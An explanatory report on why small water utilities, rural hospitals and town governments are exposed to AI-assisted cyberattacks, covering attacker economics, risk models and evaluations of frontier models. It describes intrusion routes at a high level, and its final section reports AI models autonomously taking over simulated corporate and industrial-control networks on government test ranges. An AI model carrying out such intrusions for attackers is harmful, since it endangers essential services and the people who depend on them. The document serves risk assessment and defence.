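# AI-assisted cyberattacks on small utilities, hospitals and local governments

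## Who runs essential services without security staff, and what is attacked?

AI-assisted cyberattacks are intrusions into computer systems in which the attacker uses an AI model for part of the work, such as finding a weakness, writing code to exploit it, or composing a message to deceive an employee. Any organisation with a network can suffer one, but the concern is greater for water utilities, hospitals and local governments that run essential services with little or no security staff, because their defences were weak well before AI could help attackers. They are called "small operators" here, though some serve many people. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for the US Congress, said in *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2024) that advances in AI could make attackers of water systems faster and more effective. How much difference that makes depends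 on how much AI adds to attackers' abilities and on the state of the organisations they attack.

### A water supplier, a hospital and a city hall

East Rio Hondo Water Supply Corporation supplies about 9,300 customers in rural southern Texas. The employee who took charge of its cybersecurity had no previous training in it, according to the Cyber Readiness Institute's *Water Utilities Need Cyber Support*, which describes a training pilot for water utilities. Other utilities in the pilot relied entirely on outside IT firms, and some respondents described themselves as "the only employee".

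Sky Lakes Medical Center in southern Oregon has 90 beds and serves 120,000 people spread over 10,000 square miles. The nearest other hospital is 72 miles away. In 2020 attackers hit it with ransomware, malicious software that locks an organisation's data so that the attacker can demand payment. According to *The rural hospital cybersecurity landscape*, a Microsoft white paper by Burchfield, Clark and Kreofsky (2025), the attack severely disrupted clinical work for 28 days, and staff used 60,000 sheets of paper. The hospital had to rebuild or replace 2,500 computers, and typing the paper records into the system took six months. Sky Lakes refused to pay the ransom and spent $10 million.

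Examples of attacks on small local governments are harder to find. The American Water Works Association (AWWA), the main professional body for American water suppliers, cites the summer 2025 ransomware attack on St. Paul, Minnesota, in *Is your utility vulnerable to cyberattacks?* (2025) as a familiar sort of attack on office systems, but St. Paul is a state capital. A small town is organized in much the same way, with fewer staff. The council that sets the water rate also pays for roads and police, and the town's own computers may send out the water bills. GAO describes a 2019 ransomware attack on a major city's offices that left the public works department unable to bill customers for several months, although nobody had attacked the water system itself.

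### Office computers and plant equipment

A water utility runs two sets of computers. Its office IT handles email, billing and customer records. Its operational technology (OT) runs physical equipment. It reads tank levels, starts and stops pumps, opens valves and doses chemicals. Hospitals depend more heavily on IT. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (2026) notes that when ransomware locks a hospital's systems, staff can lose patient records, diagnostic tools, medication histories and communications, and must fall back on paper methods that younger clinicians have rarely used.

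The part of OT that directly controls machinery is the programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer wired to sensors and machines. For example, a sensor in a hilltop water tank sends the water level to a PLC, which compares it with limits programmed by an engineer. The PLC starts a pump when the water is too low and stops it when the tank is full. It also sends the readings to a screen, where an operator can watch several sites and override the automatic settings. Anyone who can change the limits or send an override can therefore control the pump.

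Thirty years ago that person generally had to be in the building. GAO's interviewees attributed the change to remote connections. One operator may have to run several small systems scattered over a wide area, and a remote connection lets that operator answer an alarm without a long drive. Equipment suppliers and integrators, the contractors who install and maintain industrial control equipment, also use remote connections for maintenance. These connections save labour for utilities that are short of staff, so the shortage is one reason outsiders can reach the equipment.

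Some of this equipment is internet-exposed, meaning that anyone on the internet can reach it. In late 2023 attackers affiliated with Iran took over PLCs at water systems in several states, and GAO reports that the devices were improperly open to the internet and protected by default passwords. In July 2026 attacks that the US government tentatively attributed to Iran hit water systems in at least 12 states, as News From The States reported in *Cyber threats an immense and global challenge for New Hampshire's water suppliers* (2026). Equipment that isn't directly exposed can still be vulnerable through the office network. If no firewall (a device or program that controls traffic between networks) separates IT from OT, an intruder who starts with an employee's email may be able to reach the pump controls.

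Attackers who get in either lock and steal data or disrupt physical equipment. After a November 2023 attack on a Texas water district, its telephones stopped working for a time and a ransomware group posted evidence that it had stolen more than 33,000 files. The district said its water and wastewater operations continued. Physical disruption is rarer in the public record and has mostly been brief so far. AWWA lists a Texas facility where a tank overflowed for 30 minutes in 2024 and a small Indiana plant that had to switch to manual controls the same year.

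The two outcomes can overlap. In July 2021 ransomware locked a control computer at a water and wastewater system in Maine, and staff ran the system by hand until they restored the computer. Manual operation is a water plant's main fallback, but officials told GAO that operators may lack the skill for it, because practising means switching off automation that customers depend on.

### How large the shortage is

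The Congressional Research Service's *Small Water Systems* puts the number of public water systems in the United States at about 144,650, including campgrounds and petrol stations with their own supply. Nearly 50,000 of these are community water systems, which serve the same residents all year. More than 91% of those, or some 45,000 separate organisations, serve 10,000 people or fewer.

According to GAO, about 80% of community water systems serve fewer than 3,300 people each, and together they reach only about 8% of the population. Similarly, 79% of wastewater systems together treat the sewage of roughly 10% of the population. Good security at a few thousand large utilities would therefore protect most people's water, but tens of thousands of smaller plants would be no more secure than they are now.

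England and Wales organised the same service very differently. The National Academies' *Safe Water From Every Tap* (1997) cites figures from 1977, before privatisation, when 10 regional bodies and 22 companies served 99% of a population of 50 million, or about 1.5 million people each. The comparison is old and concerns structure, not the quality of security, but it shows how larger organisations can spread the cost of security staff over more people. If a security specialist costs $120,000 a year, that is 8 cents per person across 1.5 million people and $40 per person in a town of 3,000. With only one specialist, the town would still have nobody on watch at night.

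Sector representatives told GAO that the largest American utilities may employ security professionals but that small and medium-sized ones generally do not. The smaller utilities rely on plant operators with little or no security knowledge, or they pay outside contractors. The Cyber Readiness Institute asked participants in its pilot what might stop them from acting on their training. Of the 57 who completed the survey, 26 cited a lack of security personnel and 24 a lack of funding. These utilities had volunteered for a security course, so they were probably more interested in security than average.

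AWWA's annual survey also found that two-thirds of utility executives ranked cybersecurity and privacy among their top priorities, while a quarter of small systems had limited ability to put security measures in place, the association reported in *Cybersecurity a top priority for utilities, report finds* (2025). In the 2026 survey, nearly a quarter of small systems said they had little or no such ability, according to Smart Cities Dive. Small systems are thinly represented in these results. The 2026 survey was voluntary, and most of its 2,171 responses came from people at larger systems, according to Water Finance & Management's *Familiar issues top AWWA's State of the Water Industry report*. The true share may well be higher, because a utility with one employee is unlikely to respond.

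Inspections suggest weaker security than utilities' self-assessments do. AWWA reported in October 2025 that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which oversees the water sector, had found critical vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker can use) at 55% of 160 utilities it inspected over about a year. Those 160 are about a third of one percent of community systems, and AWWA does not explain how EPA chose them, so the percentage may not represent the whole sector. EPA later told Axios that it had identified vulnerabilities at 277 systems in 2025 (*Cyberattacks expose U.S. water vulnerabilities*).

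In a 2021 survey, only 31% of responding utilities had identified all the OT on their networks, and 38% all the IT, according to *Cybersecurity* (2021) from WaterISAC, the sector's centre for sharing threat information. These gaps help explain why so many flaws go unnoticed, and a utility cannot repair or disconnect a device it doesn't know about. WaterISAC began collecting answers for an updated survey in November 2025.

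The United States has roughly 2,000 rural hospitals, which serve about 46 million people. Burchfield and colleagues counted 429 of them at high financial risk as of 2022. Microsoft has since paid for security assessments at several hundred, and the first 250 or so found gaps in basic precautions. The security news site Teiss reported that only 43% of the hospitals regularly scanned for vulnerabilities or promptly installed the updates that fix them. Only 29% properly separated everyday user accounts from the privileged accounts that control a network. Without that separation, one stolen password can expose far more than one person's files. Small IT teams often lack the capacity for close, continuous monitoring, according to a Microsoft analysis quoted by TechTarget.

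Black Book Research's *Hospitals at Cybersecurity Crossroads* reports that 59% of 187 small and rural hospitals had no round-the-clock monitoring or dedicated security centre. Black Book is a market-research firm that also ranks vendors, and its figure comes from a press release, so it deserves less weight than the assessments by Microsoft's partners. Microsoft sells security products too, but its partners examined the hospitals' systems rather than only asking for opinions. Independent research is only beginning. The Rural Health Research Gateway's *Challenges to Implementing Recommended Cybersecurity Practices at Rural Hospitals*, which outlines a project funded in September 2025, starts from the premise that little information exists on the particular obstacles these hospitals face.

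Microsoft estimates that dealing with basic risks at rural hospitals would cost $70 million to $75 million, or less than $40,000 for each of 2,000 hospitals. The total is about seven times what one attack cost Sky Lakes. The money would hardly pay for continuous monitoring, but the most basic gaps seem cheap to close by the standards of health spending, though not for a hospital that is losing money.

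The evidence on small town governments is more indirect. Local governments or special districts (public bodies with a single purpose, such as supplying water) own most American utilities, so surveys of water utilities partly cover local government. But these surveys provide little information about computers in other town offices, such as the clerk's.

Security specialists have two common phrases for organisations in this position. One is the "security poverty line", the level of money and expertise below which an organisation cannot protect itself adequately. Wendy Nather coined it in 2011 as an analyst at 451 Research and developed it in a 2013 talk at the RSA security conference, according to *The Many Faces of the Security Poverty Line* (Farris, 2026), a post written largely with an AI model. The other is "target-rich, cyber-poor", which adds that these organisations have plenty for an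 attacker to hit. Its origin is less certain, but the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) popularised it, and by 2023 CISA officials were applying it to water utilities, hospitals and schools.

Organisations without security staff buy what outside help they can. A managed service provider (MSP) runs IT for many client organisations and holds privileged access to their systems. A managed detection and response (MDR) firm provides a narrower service, watching a client's systems around the clock and acting on intrusions. *Municipal Sewer & Water* reported that five MDR firms recently joined a programme for water utilities serving fewer than 10,000 people. Outside help also makes organisations dependent on their suppliers. The Rural Health Information Hub's *Cybersecurity for Rural Healthcare Facilities* warns that an attack on a supplier of outsourced services can reach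 the hospitals that rely on it.

### Why the shortage persists

The people in charge already know about these problems. In May 2026, David Hinchman, a GAO director, gave a House subcommittee almost the same list of causes that the office had given in 2024: uneven capabilities, too few workers, old technology and limited money (Hinchman, 2026, *Critical Infrastructure Protection*).

Water utilities get their money largely from customers' bills. Municipalities commonly set the rates, and Kevin Morley of AWWA told Axios that the political difficulty of raising them is a major barrier to investment. In some places customers cannot afford higher rates, or a shrinking population leaves fewer households to cover the same fixed costs. According to AWWA's *State of the Water Industry Report* (2026), many utilities struggle to recover their costs through rates and fees. Where the town owns the utility,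 water also competes with schools, roads and police for funding.

Utilities spend their limited money first on what the law requires. Federal rules oblige them to keep contaminants below set limits, find and replace lead pipes, and reduce certain long-lasting industrial chemicals known as PFAS. Officials told GAO that because security is largely voluntary, it often gets minimal funding or none. A manager who puts off a security upgrade will notice no difference in most years, whereas skipping a water-quality test immediately breaks a rule.

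Rural hospitals are in the same position for different reasons. They have fewer patients than urban hospitals to cover high fixed costs, and insurers pay them less. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *On the Edge* (2025) defines a "resource-constrained" provider by its finances, isolation and the kind of patients it serves, not by size alone. TechTarget reported that security at such hospitals competes with spending that brings in revenue and keeps the hospital open. One person quoted in the article said that each staff member at a critical access hospital (a federal category for small, remote hospitals) does about five jobs a day.

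Low pay makes hiring difficult even where a budget exists. Small utilities told GAO that they could not offer competitive salaries to security professionals, and many have trouble keeping ordinary plant operators. A hospital or utility that hires a single security specialist loses its whole security capability when that person leaves.

Old equipment is a further problem, which higher salaries alone would not solve. Control systems last for decades, and their designers, as Morley pointed out, had efficiency and reliability in mind. The Water Sector Cybersecurity Task Force's *Securing the Future of Water* (2025) reports that ageing OT is incompatible with modern security protocols and that utilities with less capacity often cannot afford upgrades. Installing a patch is also harder than in an office, because a water plant has to keep supplying homes, hospitals and power stations, and a faulty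 update may stop a working process. Some operators therefore leave known flaws in place. Others keep equipment that its manufacturer no longer supports, because it still works and a replacement would be expensive. To an operator who has never seen an attack, leaving the system alone is reasonable, because the risk from an update is immediate and familiar.

Lack of resources is only part of the explanation. The task force distinguishes utilities that cannot afford basic measures from better-resourced utilities that can but have other priorities. GAO's interviewees also described operators who thought their systems were too small or too rural to be targeted, and managers who were unsure they needed security staff.

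Incentives also lead to underspending on security, because the organisation that sets the budget does not bear all the harm when security fails. If a water plant stops, residents have to boil water or find another supply, and hospitals and power stations lose water they need to operate. Little of that harm appears in the utility's accounts, so even a careful manager who weighs the price of protection against the utility's own likely losses will spend less than the town would want. This argument is weaker for hospitals. Patients bear the delays in treatment, but Sky Lakes had to pay the $10 million itself, and a hospital near insolvency already has a strong reason to guard against such a bill but lacks the money to do so.

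## Why were small operators seldom attacked, and what changes when intrusion gets cheaper?

Water operators who thought their systems were too small or too rural to be targeted were often right, at least about criminals. An attacker who wants money needs the likely return to exceed the cost, and a small town rarely offered enough to justify weeks of skilled work. This protected small operators even when their security was weak. AI threatens that protection because it can do some of the skilled work.

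### The attacker's budget

Much of the reasoning comes from Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft. *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (Herley, 2016) argues that the traditional model in security engineering cannot describe everyone's situation. In that model, one defender faces one attacker who will try everything, so a single gap is fatal. Even if the world had two million attackers, the two billion people then online would outnumber them by a thousand to one. Most of those people ignored most security advice and came to no regular harm, which is hard to explain if every gap is fatal.

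Herley replaced the determined attacker with one who has to make a profit. An attack is worth making only if

probability of success × gain from success > cost.

The left side is an average over failed and successful attacks. The attacker's cost includes finding a suitable victim, breaking in, and turning the access into money.

Whether small operators are attacked also depends on how an attacker's effort grows with the number of victims. Sending a fraudulent email to two million people takes hardly more effort than sending it to one million. Herley's *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010) calls such attacks scalable, and everyone with an email address receives them, including small operators. Other attacks require work on each victim, so the effort grows in proportion to the number of victims. Extorting a particular hospital traditionally required such work, because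 somebody had to learn how its network was arranged, find its essential systems and decide how much to demand. In Herley's analysis, an attacker who puts effort into each victim reaches far fewer people than a mass mailer does, and has to compensate by choosing victims of above-average value. Most potential victims are not worth the effort and never experience such an attack.

Attackers have difficulty identifying profitable victims. Suppose one organisation in 10,000 would be profitable to attack and the attacker needs one attempt in 20 to succeed. The attacker then needs a visible sign that is about 500 times as common among profitable victims as among the rest. By comparison, on the figures Herley cites, a mammogram is positive about 14 times as often in women with breast cancer as in women without it. Water utilities and hospitals are easier to pick out than anonymous internet users,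 since anyone can look up what they do and often what they spend. But an outsider cannot easily tell which ones have good backups or answer to a council that would refuse to pay.

The last obstacle is getting paid. Thieves can use only a minority of the bank passwords they steal, because banks reverse fraudulent transfers and few people are available to pass the money on. Ransomware avoids this problem because the victim pays the attacker directly. Herley mentioned it only briefly, as a method that works best on people without good backups. Ransomware has since become a large business, but it concentrates on rich victims. According to *Ransomware 3.0* (2025), which describes a research prototype of AI-run extortion, average payouts had passed $2 million by 2025 and gangs preferred a few prominent victims to many small ones.

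### Skilled labour as the limit

Most of an attacker's cost was labour. Murphy and Stone (2025) argue in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* that vulnerable targets were always plentiful, but a shortage of trained people limited the number of attacks. Attackers had to choose a target, find their way through an unfamiliar network and make sense of what they found. People with these skills can earn a comfortable legal living in any country with a software industry. The risk of arrest also put off some people who could have made a profit.

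Murphy and Stone use the term "trailing-edge organizations" for those that run old software, have few security staff and install patches slowly. Such organisations are common. In a British government survey that they cite, only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks. Their main example is Equifax, a large credit-reporting company that had a security chief and regular audits. In 2017 it overlooked one old system when installing a critical patch, and attackers took the records of about 148 million Americans. A town hall has far fewer machines, but often nobody whose job is to keep track of them.

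The cost of labour also protected little-used software. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr et al., 2025) describes the value of an attack as the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding a flaw and writing the exploit. An exploit for a program with 10,000 users is probably much cheaper to write than one for a program with 10 million, but it isn't 1,000 times cheaper, so attackers concentrated on popular software. By this reasoning, a billing package sold to a few hundred towns was fairly safe even if its code was poor.

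### An example with invented numbers

The figures in this example are invented. A criminal group considers attacking a town of 3,000 people that could pay a $50,000 ransom. One attempt in ten ends in payment, so the expected return is $5,000. The attack would take 100 hours of skilled work, which the group values at $80 an hour. The group would spend $8,000 worth of labor for an expected return of $5,000, so it doesn't attack.

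Now suppose AI does four-fifths of the work and costs $400 to run. The remaining 20 hours cost $1,600, for a total of $2,000, and the group makes an average profit of $3,000. The table also includes a large hospital group for comparison.

| Invented figures | Town, without AI | Town, with AI | Hospital group, without AI | Hospital group, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ransom | $50,000 | $50,000 | $2,000,000 | $2,000,000 |
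| Chance of payment | 10% | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Expected return | $5,000 | $5,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Skilled hours | 100 | 20 | 400 | 80 |
| Total cost | $8,000 | $2,000 | $32,000 | $8,000 |
| Average profit | −$3,000 | $3,000 | $68,000 | $92,000 |
| Profit per skilled hour | −$30 | $150 | $170 | $1,150 |

A fall in the cost of intrusion changes an attacker's decision only for targets whose expected return lies between the new cost and the old one. The hospital group was already worth attacking at the old cost, and a hamlet with an expected return of $1,000 is still not worth attacking at the new one. The number of newly exposed organisations therefore depends on how many fall between the two costs.

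*Network Reciprocity Shapes Evolutionary Cybersecurity Dynamics* (2026), a game-theory paper, states the same condition from the defender's side. An attack is unprofitable when the defender's chance of blocking it exceeds 1 − cost/gain. For the invented town, that threshold is 84% without AI and 96% with it. The town blocks 90% of attempts in both cases, which is enough to deter the group without AI but not with it.

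The prototype in *Ransomware 3.0* used about $0.70 of AI per run at OpenAI's GPT-5 prices, and the paper concludes that smaller victims could become profitable. But the $0.70 covers only the use of the model. Herley's cost also includes finding victims and collecting the money, which don't necessarily get cheaper when AI does. Mistakes by the AI matter less here than in most uses. As Carlini and colleagues point out, if 10% of attempts fail because the model wrongly identifies a flaw, the attacker loses only about 10% of the value.

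### More attackers and less time to patch

Murphy and Stone expect AI to widen the pool of attackers as well as reduce labour costs. Attackers used to need a grounding in computer science, but AI can guide a beginner through the work and may eventually do almost everything except name the target.

Murphy and Stone also expect investigators to have more trouble identifying attackers. Investigators look for reused code, working hours and personal habits, and ask who would benefit. AI can write fresh code for each attack and work at any hour, and if many more people can attack, motive does less to narrow the list of suspects. A lower risk of arrest would encourage people whom the law now deters. They accept that investigators will eventually develop new methods. The prediction that attackers will be harder to identify is the most speculative part of their argument, because an attacker who uses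 a commercial AI service may also leave records with the company that runs it.

Their point about time is more solid. When a supplier publishes a patch, it also alerts attackers to the flaw. Turning a patch into a working exploit used to take enough skill that many attacks began only after a researcher published a demonstration. One of the pair reports using an AI model to produce working exploits for several serious flaws within hours. Organisations that take months to install a patch will therefore be exposed for more of that time.

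Slow patching was dangerous even before AI. In 2017 WannaCry, ransomware that spread by itself between unpatched computers, infected hundreds of thousands of machines and severely disrupted Britain's National Health Service for a day. Microsoft had released the patch two months earlier. An attack can be a disaster for the victim even when it earns the attacker little or nothing. WannaCry caused more than $4 billion in losses, but victims paid only about $250,000 in ransom. The attackers got no ransom from Sky Lakes, but the hospital still spent $10 million.

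Some small operators can't patch quickly because the flaw is in equipment that only the manufacturer can update. After researchers disclosed a serious flaw in widely used encryption software in 2014, owners of affected industrial control systems had to wait weeks for manufacturers to rebuild and test their products. Owners whose manufacturer had gone out of business never got an update.

### Would criminals bother with small victims?

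Attackers will pass over a profitable target if a better one is available. In the invented example, AI lets the attackers earn $150 per skilled hour on the town but $1,150 per skilled hour on the hospital group. As long as they can find enough rich victims, they have no reason to attack the town.

That could change if large organisations improve their defences, if newcomers who lack the skill to attack a hospital group look for easier targets, or if AI becomes able to carry out easy intrusions almost alone. If attacking the town took one skilled hour instead of 20, the attack would cost $480 and make a profit of $4,520, nearly four times the hourly profit from the hospital group. For small operators, it matters more whether AI can carry out a simple intrusion unaided than how much it helps experts with a difficult one.

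Other bottlenecks have little to do with technical skill. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, asked nine security experts about ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies. Some thought that the hardest step for a newcomer was getting accepted by an established gang. One gang, LockBit, required a deposit of one bitcoin. A newcomer could work alone with old, freely available code, but victims find a threat more credible when it comes from a gang they have heard of. The experts also doubted that gangs would want to make many more attacks, since that might draw attention to them.

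Negotiation may be hard to automate too. Whether a victim pays often depends on company policy, and too large a demand may put the company out of business. Some experts thought AI could help by finding more damaging material or writing more persuasive messages, but others thought professional negotiators would easily outmatch it. After a payment, the gang still has to launder the money. If such costs averaged another $3,000 per attempt, they would wipe out the profit from the invented town.

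Some criminals may also hold back for fear of provoking a government. Murphy and Stone reply that this restraint is harder to maintain when many more people can attack, and that attackers cannot reliably predict the damage. The 2021 ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline led to panic buying of petrol across the American South, and the alleged attackers later said they had not intended such disruption. The point about unpredictable damage is the weaker reply, because a cautious criminal who cannot predict the damage may decide to avoid utilities. Still, fear of retaliation probably protects a major pipeline better than a small town, because a gang that locks a few municipal billing computers has little reason to expect a response from the national government.

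### Attackers who do not need a profit

Herley's argument and the model of Carlini and colleagues cover only attackers who want money. A state-backed group that wants to frighten the public or prepare for a war does not care whether a town can pay, so being poor does not protect the town.

Carlini and colleagues thought that the AI of early 2025 would add little to sophisticated state operations, because governments already had all the resources they needed. That may be true of any single important target, but even a government has a limited number of skilled people and has to choose where to use them. If, to use invented numbers again, an intrusion takes 100 hours, a unit with 10,000 working hours a year can carry out 100 of them. If AI reduces the time to 20 hours, the same unit can carry out 500, and some of the extra 400 may be against targets that would not have justified 100 hours of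 work.

AI saves attackers less effort where an attack was already easy. The 2023 takeover of exposed water-system controllers with default passwords needed little skill, so AI could not have made it much easier. AI would save a state-backed group more time at utilities that have taken basic precautions and whose networks an intruder has to study.

### Offence and defence

Defenders can use AI as well, so cheaper attacks do not settle which side gains overall. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, examine what happens when both sides get better at finding flaws. In their model a system has N flaws. The attacker finds A of them at random, and the defender finds and fixes D. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender missed, which on average number

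A × (N − D) / N.

If a system has 10 flaws and the attacker and defender each find two at random, the attacker has an average of 1.6 usable flaws, the ones the defender missed. If each finds five, the average rises to 2.5. It falls back to 1.6 when each finds eight, and to zero when both find all 10. Equal improvement therefore helps the attacker at first and the defender later.

The simple version assumes that no new flaws appear and that attackers and defenders find flaws independently of each other. If both use similar AI tools and tend to find the same flaws, the defender does better. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore think automation could help either side in the short term. In the long run, they expect it to help defenders if defenders' tools can find most flaws faster than programmers introduce new ones.

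Small operators may miss that benefit, because it depends on the defender keeping pace. If the defender still finds only two flaws while the attacker goes from finding two to finding eight, the number of usable flaws rises from 1.6 to 6.4. If a supplier used AI to find and fix nine of the 10 flaws in a controller, a plant that never installed the patches would still have all 10, and attackers could learn about nine of them from the patches. Murphy and Stone similarly object that the debate over which side AI favours rests on the assumption that defenders respond to a growing threat, when many organisations do not.

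*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) questions the debate over whether attackers or defenders are ahead for another reason. The aim is to help defenders either way, so the paper considers it more useful to ask how AI will shift the balance. Shifting it deliberately may be hard. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that tools for detecting flaws may also help attackers find and exploit them, and it treats how to steer the balance towards safety as an open question.

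### Estimating the increase in harm

Murray and colleagues, several of whom work at SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management, have tried to put numbers on how AI changes the threat. They calculate the expected yearly harm from a type of attack as

number of attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success.

Expected harm is the product of four factors, so if AI raised each by half, expected harm would be about five times as high. One of those factors, the probability of success, is itself a product, because in the models an attack fails if any of its steps fails. An attack with five steps, each with a 70% chance of success, works 17% of the time. If each chance rises to 80%, the attack works 33% of the time.

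The team applied this formula to nine scenarios. They range from an amateur who diverts invoice payments to a leading state that steals designs from a weapons maker. The seven in between are data theft, the sale of stolen passwords, an attack that overloads a company's online services, ransomware against a smaller and a larger company, and sabotage of a smaller and a larger electric utility.

For each scenario, the team first estimated the harm without AI, using past incidents and reports on known attackers. These baselines are uncertain because attackers publish little about what they do and victims sometimes don't disclose attacks. The team then estimated how each factor would change if attackers had an AI that could solve particular problems from two benchmarks, or standard tests. Cybench is a set of exercises from hacking competitions, and BountyBench uses real flaws from programmes that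 pay people to report them. No data directly link scores on either test to the number of active criminals or the damage they do, so the estimates depend on judgement.

Human experts supplied that judgement for only one scenario, ransomware against the smaller company. The team approached 43 people, and nine agreed to join a Delphi study, in which participants make separate estimates, discuss them and then estimate again. The scenario required 50 estimates per expert in each round. For the other eight scenarios, the team had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five different experts, and one human expert checked the answers for implausible values.

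The team also ran the simulated experts on the ransomware scenario and compared their estimates with the people's. Their probabilities were within 6% of the human estimates on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. The humans also expected a larger increase in total harm, by a factor that could exceed ten. The simulated experts may have been too cautious, or the people may have overestimated, but the study had no real outcomes to check either against.

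With the AI available in autumn 2025, the estimated harm rose in seven of the nine scenarios. It fell for espionage and for ransomware against the larger company, but this is weak evidence that AI makes those attacks less dangerous. The simulated experts did suggest that unreliable AI tools might hinder skilled attackers, but they also tended to give narrower ranges than the baseline, which lowered the average wherever the baseline included a small chance of very high values.

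Murray and colleagues separately calculate "volume uplift", the increase in the number of attacks. They multiply the number of attackers by the attempts each one makes, and divide by the same product without AI. The number of attacks generally rose, most of all for invoice fraud by amateurs and data theft by very small groups. But a rise in attempts per attacker was not the main reason for the change in harm in any scenario. The simulated experts gave the risk of detection and a lack of infrastructure as limits on attackers. This is some evidence against the simplest version of the cost argument, in which each gang responds to cheaper attacks by making many more of them.

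The two ransomware scenarios fit the cost argument better. The estimated number of attackers rose for the smaller company but hardly changed for the larger one, and successful attacks increased much more against the smaller company. The infrastructure results are mixed. The number of attackers rose more for the larger utility than for the smaller one, especially at the highest level of AI ability, but successful attacks on the larger utility increased less.

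Neither infrastructure scenario resembles a small operator. The "small" utility is a regional electricity distributor with about 500,000 customers, more than 50 times as many as East Rio Hondo, and yearly revenue of $1 billion to $2 billion. Its attacker is one of the world's more capable state organisations. The smaller company in the ransomware scenario has 75 to 250 employees and revenue of $10 million to $50 million. Some rural hospitals may be about that size, but a waterworks with one employee is far smaller.

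The risk models' "state of the art" is also out of date. It assumes an AI that scores 55% on Cybench and 12.5% on BountyBench, and Murray and colleagues suspected even then that the BountyBench figure was too low, because nobody had added newer AI models to its public results. Cybench scores had already risen quickly from May 2024, when a leading model solved only 12.5% of the tasks, and they have risen a great deal since 2025. The team also modelled an AI that can solve every task in both tests, which produced much higher estimates of harm. For Cybench at least, that version is probably closer to what AI can do in late 2026. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions and recommend the risk models mainly for comparing risks.

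Updated scores would not fix how the models treat profit. In a discussion of SaferAI's post *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a reader asked whether the number of attacks would rise sharply if attacks became very profitable, and whether defenders would then respond. The SaferAI team conceded that the models treat all their factors as independent. In the models, a higher chance of success therefore does not attract more attackers, although under the cost argument it should. The models also leave out new defences, which could make the estimates too high.

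A second set of expert estimates, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, concerns worms, programs that spread by themselves as WannaCry did. A worm is the extreme case of a scalable attack, so it can hit a small operator even if no attacker would have chosen it. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* asked experts to suppose that AI that could create such worms was widely available. Their median estimate of expected yearly damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars, and the estimated chance of at least one worm causing $10 billion or more of damage in 2026 roughly tripled. The sample was small, and the experts had only fragmentary evidence.

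## How much do tests show AI adding to an attacker's ability?

The SaferAI risk models relied on two sets of hacking exercises. Leading AI models now solve nearly everything in one of them, and testers have since built harder exercises. For small operators, the measure that matters is uplift, the extra ability, speed or scale that an attacker gains from AI. Measuring uplift directly requires comparing two similar groups of people, only one of which has AI, and few cybersecurity studies do this. Most published tests instead give an AI model a target and record how far it gets on its own, and some also record the cost.

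### AI working alone

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models before and after release, has published many of the best measurements. Its simplest exercises each test one skill on a self-contained target, and range from tasks for technically minded beginners to tasks that usually require more than 10 years' experience. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, no model could complete an expert-level exercise before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time. Anthropic considered the model too dangerous for general release and gave it only to selected organisations, to help them secure their software.

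AISI also uses these exercises to estimate a model's "time horizon", which is how long a human expert would need for tasks the model completes 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, had a time horizon of 16 minutes. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI says it estimated in November 2025 that the horizon was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 every 4.7 months. The horizon would grow almost threefold in a year at the first rate and almost sixfold at the second. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend, but the exercises were too short to show by how much. Only six would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time.

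A real intrusion combines many skills, and one failure can end it. AISI therefore builds cyber ranges, simulated networks on which it can safely test a whole attack. One range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network of about 20 machines. The model starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps to take it over, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Each run can use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes.

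Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in three of 10 runs, and it completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps. Within weeks, GPT-5.5 had finished two of 10 runs, and Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) observed that defenders were losing their promised head start faster than expected. A newer version of Mythos Preview later finished six of 10 runs.

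With only 10 runs, three successes are consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate of about 7% to 65%, and six successes with a rate of about 26% to 88%. Small differences between two models therefore mean little, but the rise across many models is hard to explain by chance. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) reported in a joint assessment with AISI that four publicly released commercial models had finished the range by the summer, the best of them in seven of 10 runs.

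One AISI range, "Cooling Tower", focuses on operational technology. The first version of Mythos Preview could not finish it, but it got stuck in the office-IT part, so the test showed little about its ability with industrial equipment. The newer version finished the range in three of 10 runs, which AISI describes as the first time any model had completed it. This is the most relevant result of 2026 for water plants, but it comes from one model in 10 runs at one simulated site.

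### The hardest range so far

AISI planted a weakness in The Last Ones so that there would be a way through, but its newest range has no planted route. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models took over the network without human help in every completed run, 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. A result of 12 out of 12 is consistent with a true success rate as low as about 74%, which is still far above anything AISI had seen on its easier ranges in April.

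Zero Energy imitates the office network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every attempt. The Decoder reported that the same model nearly finishes The Last Ones, so Zero Energy seems considerably harder.

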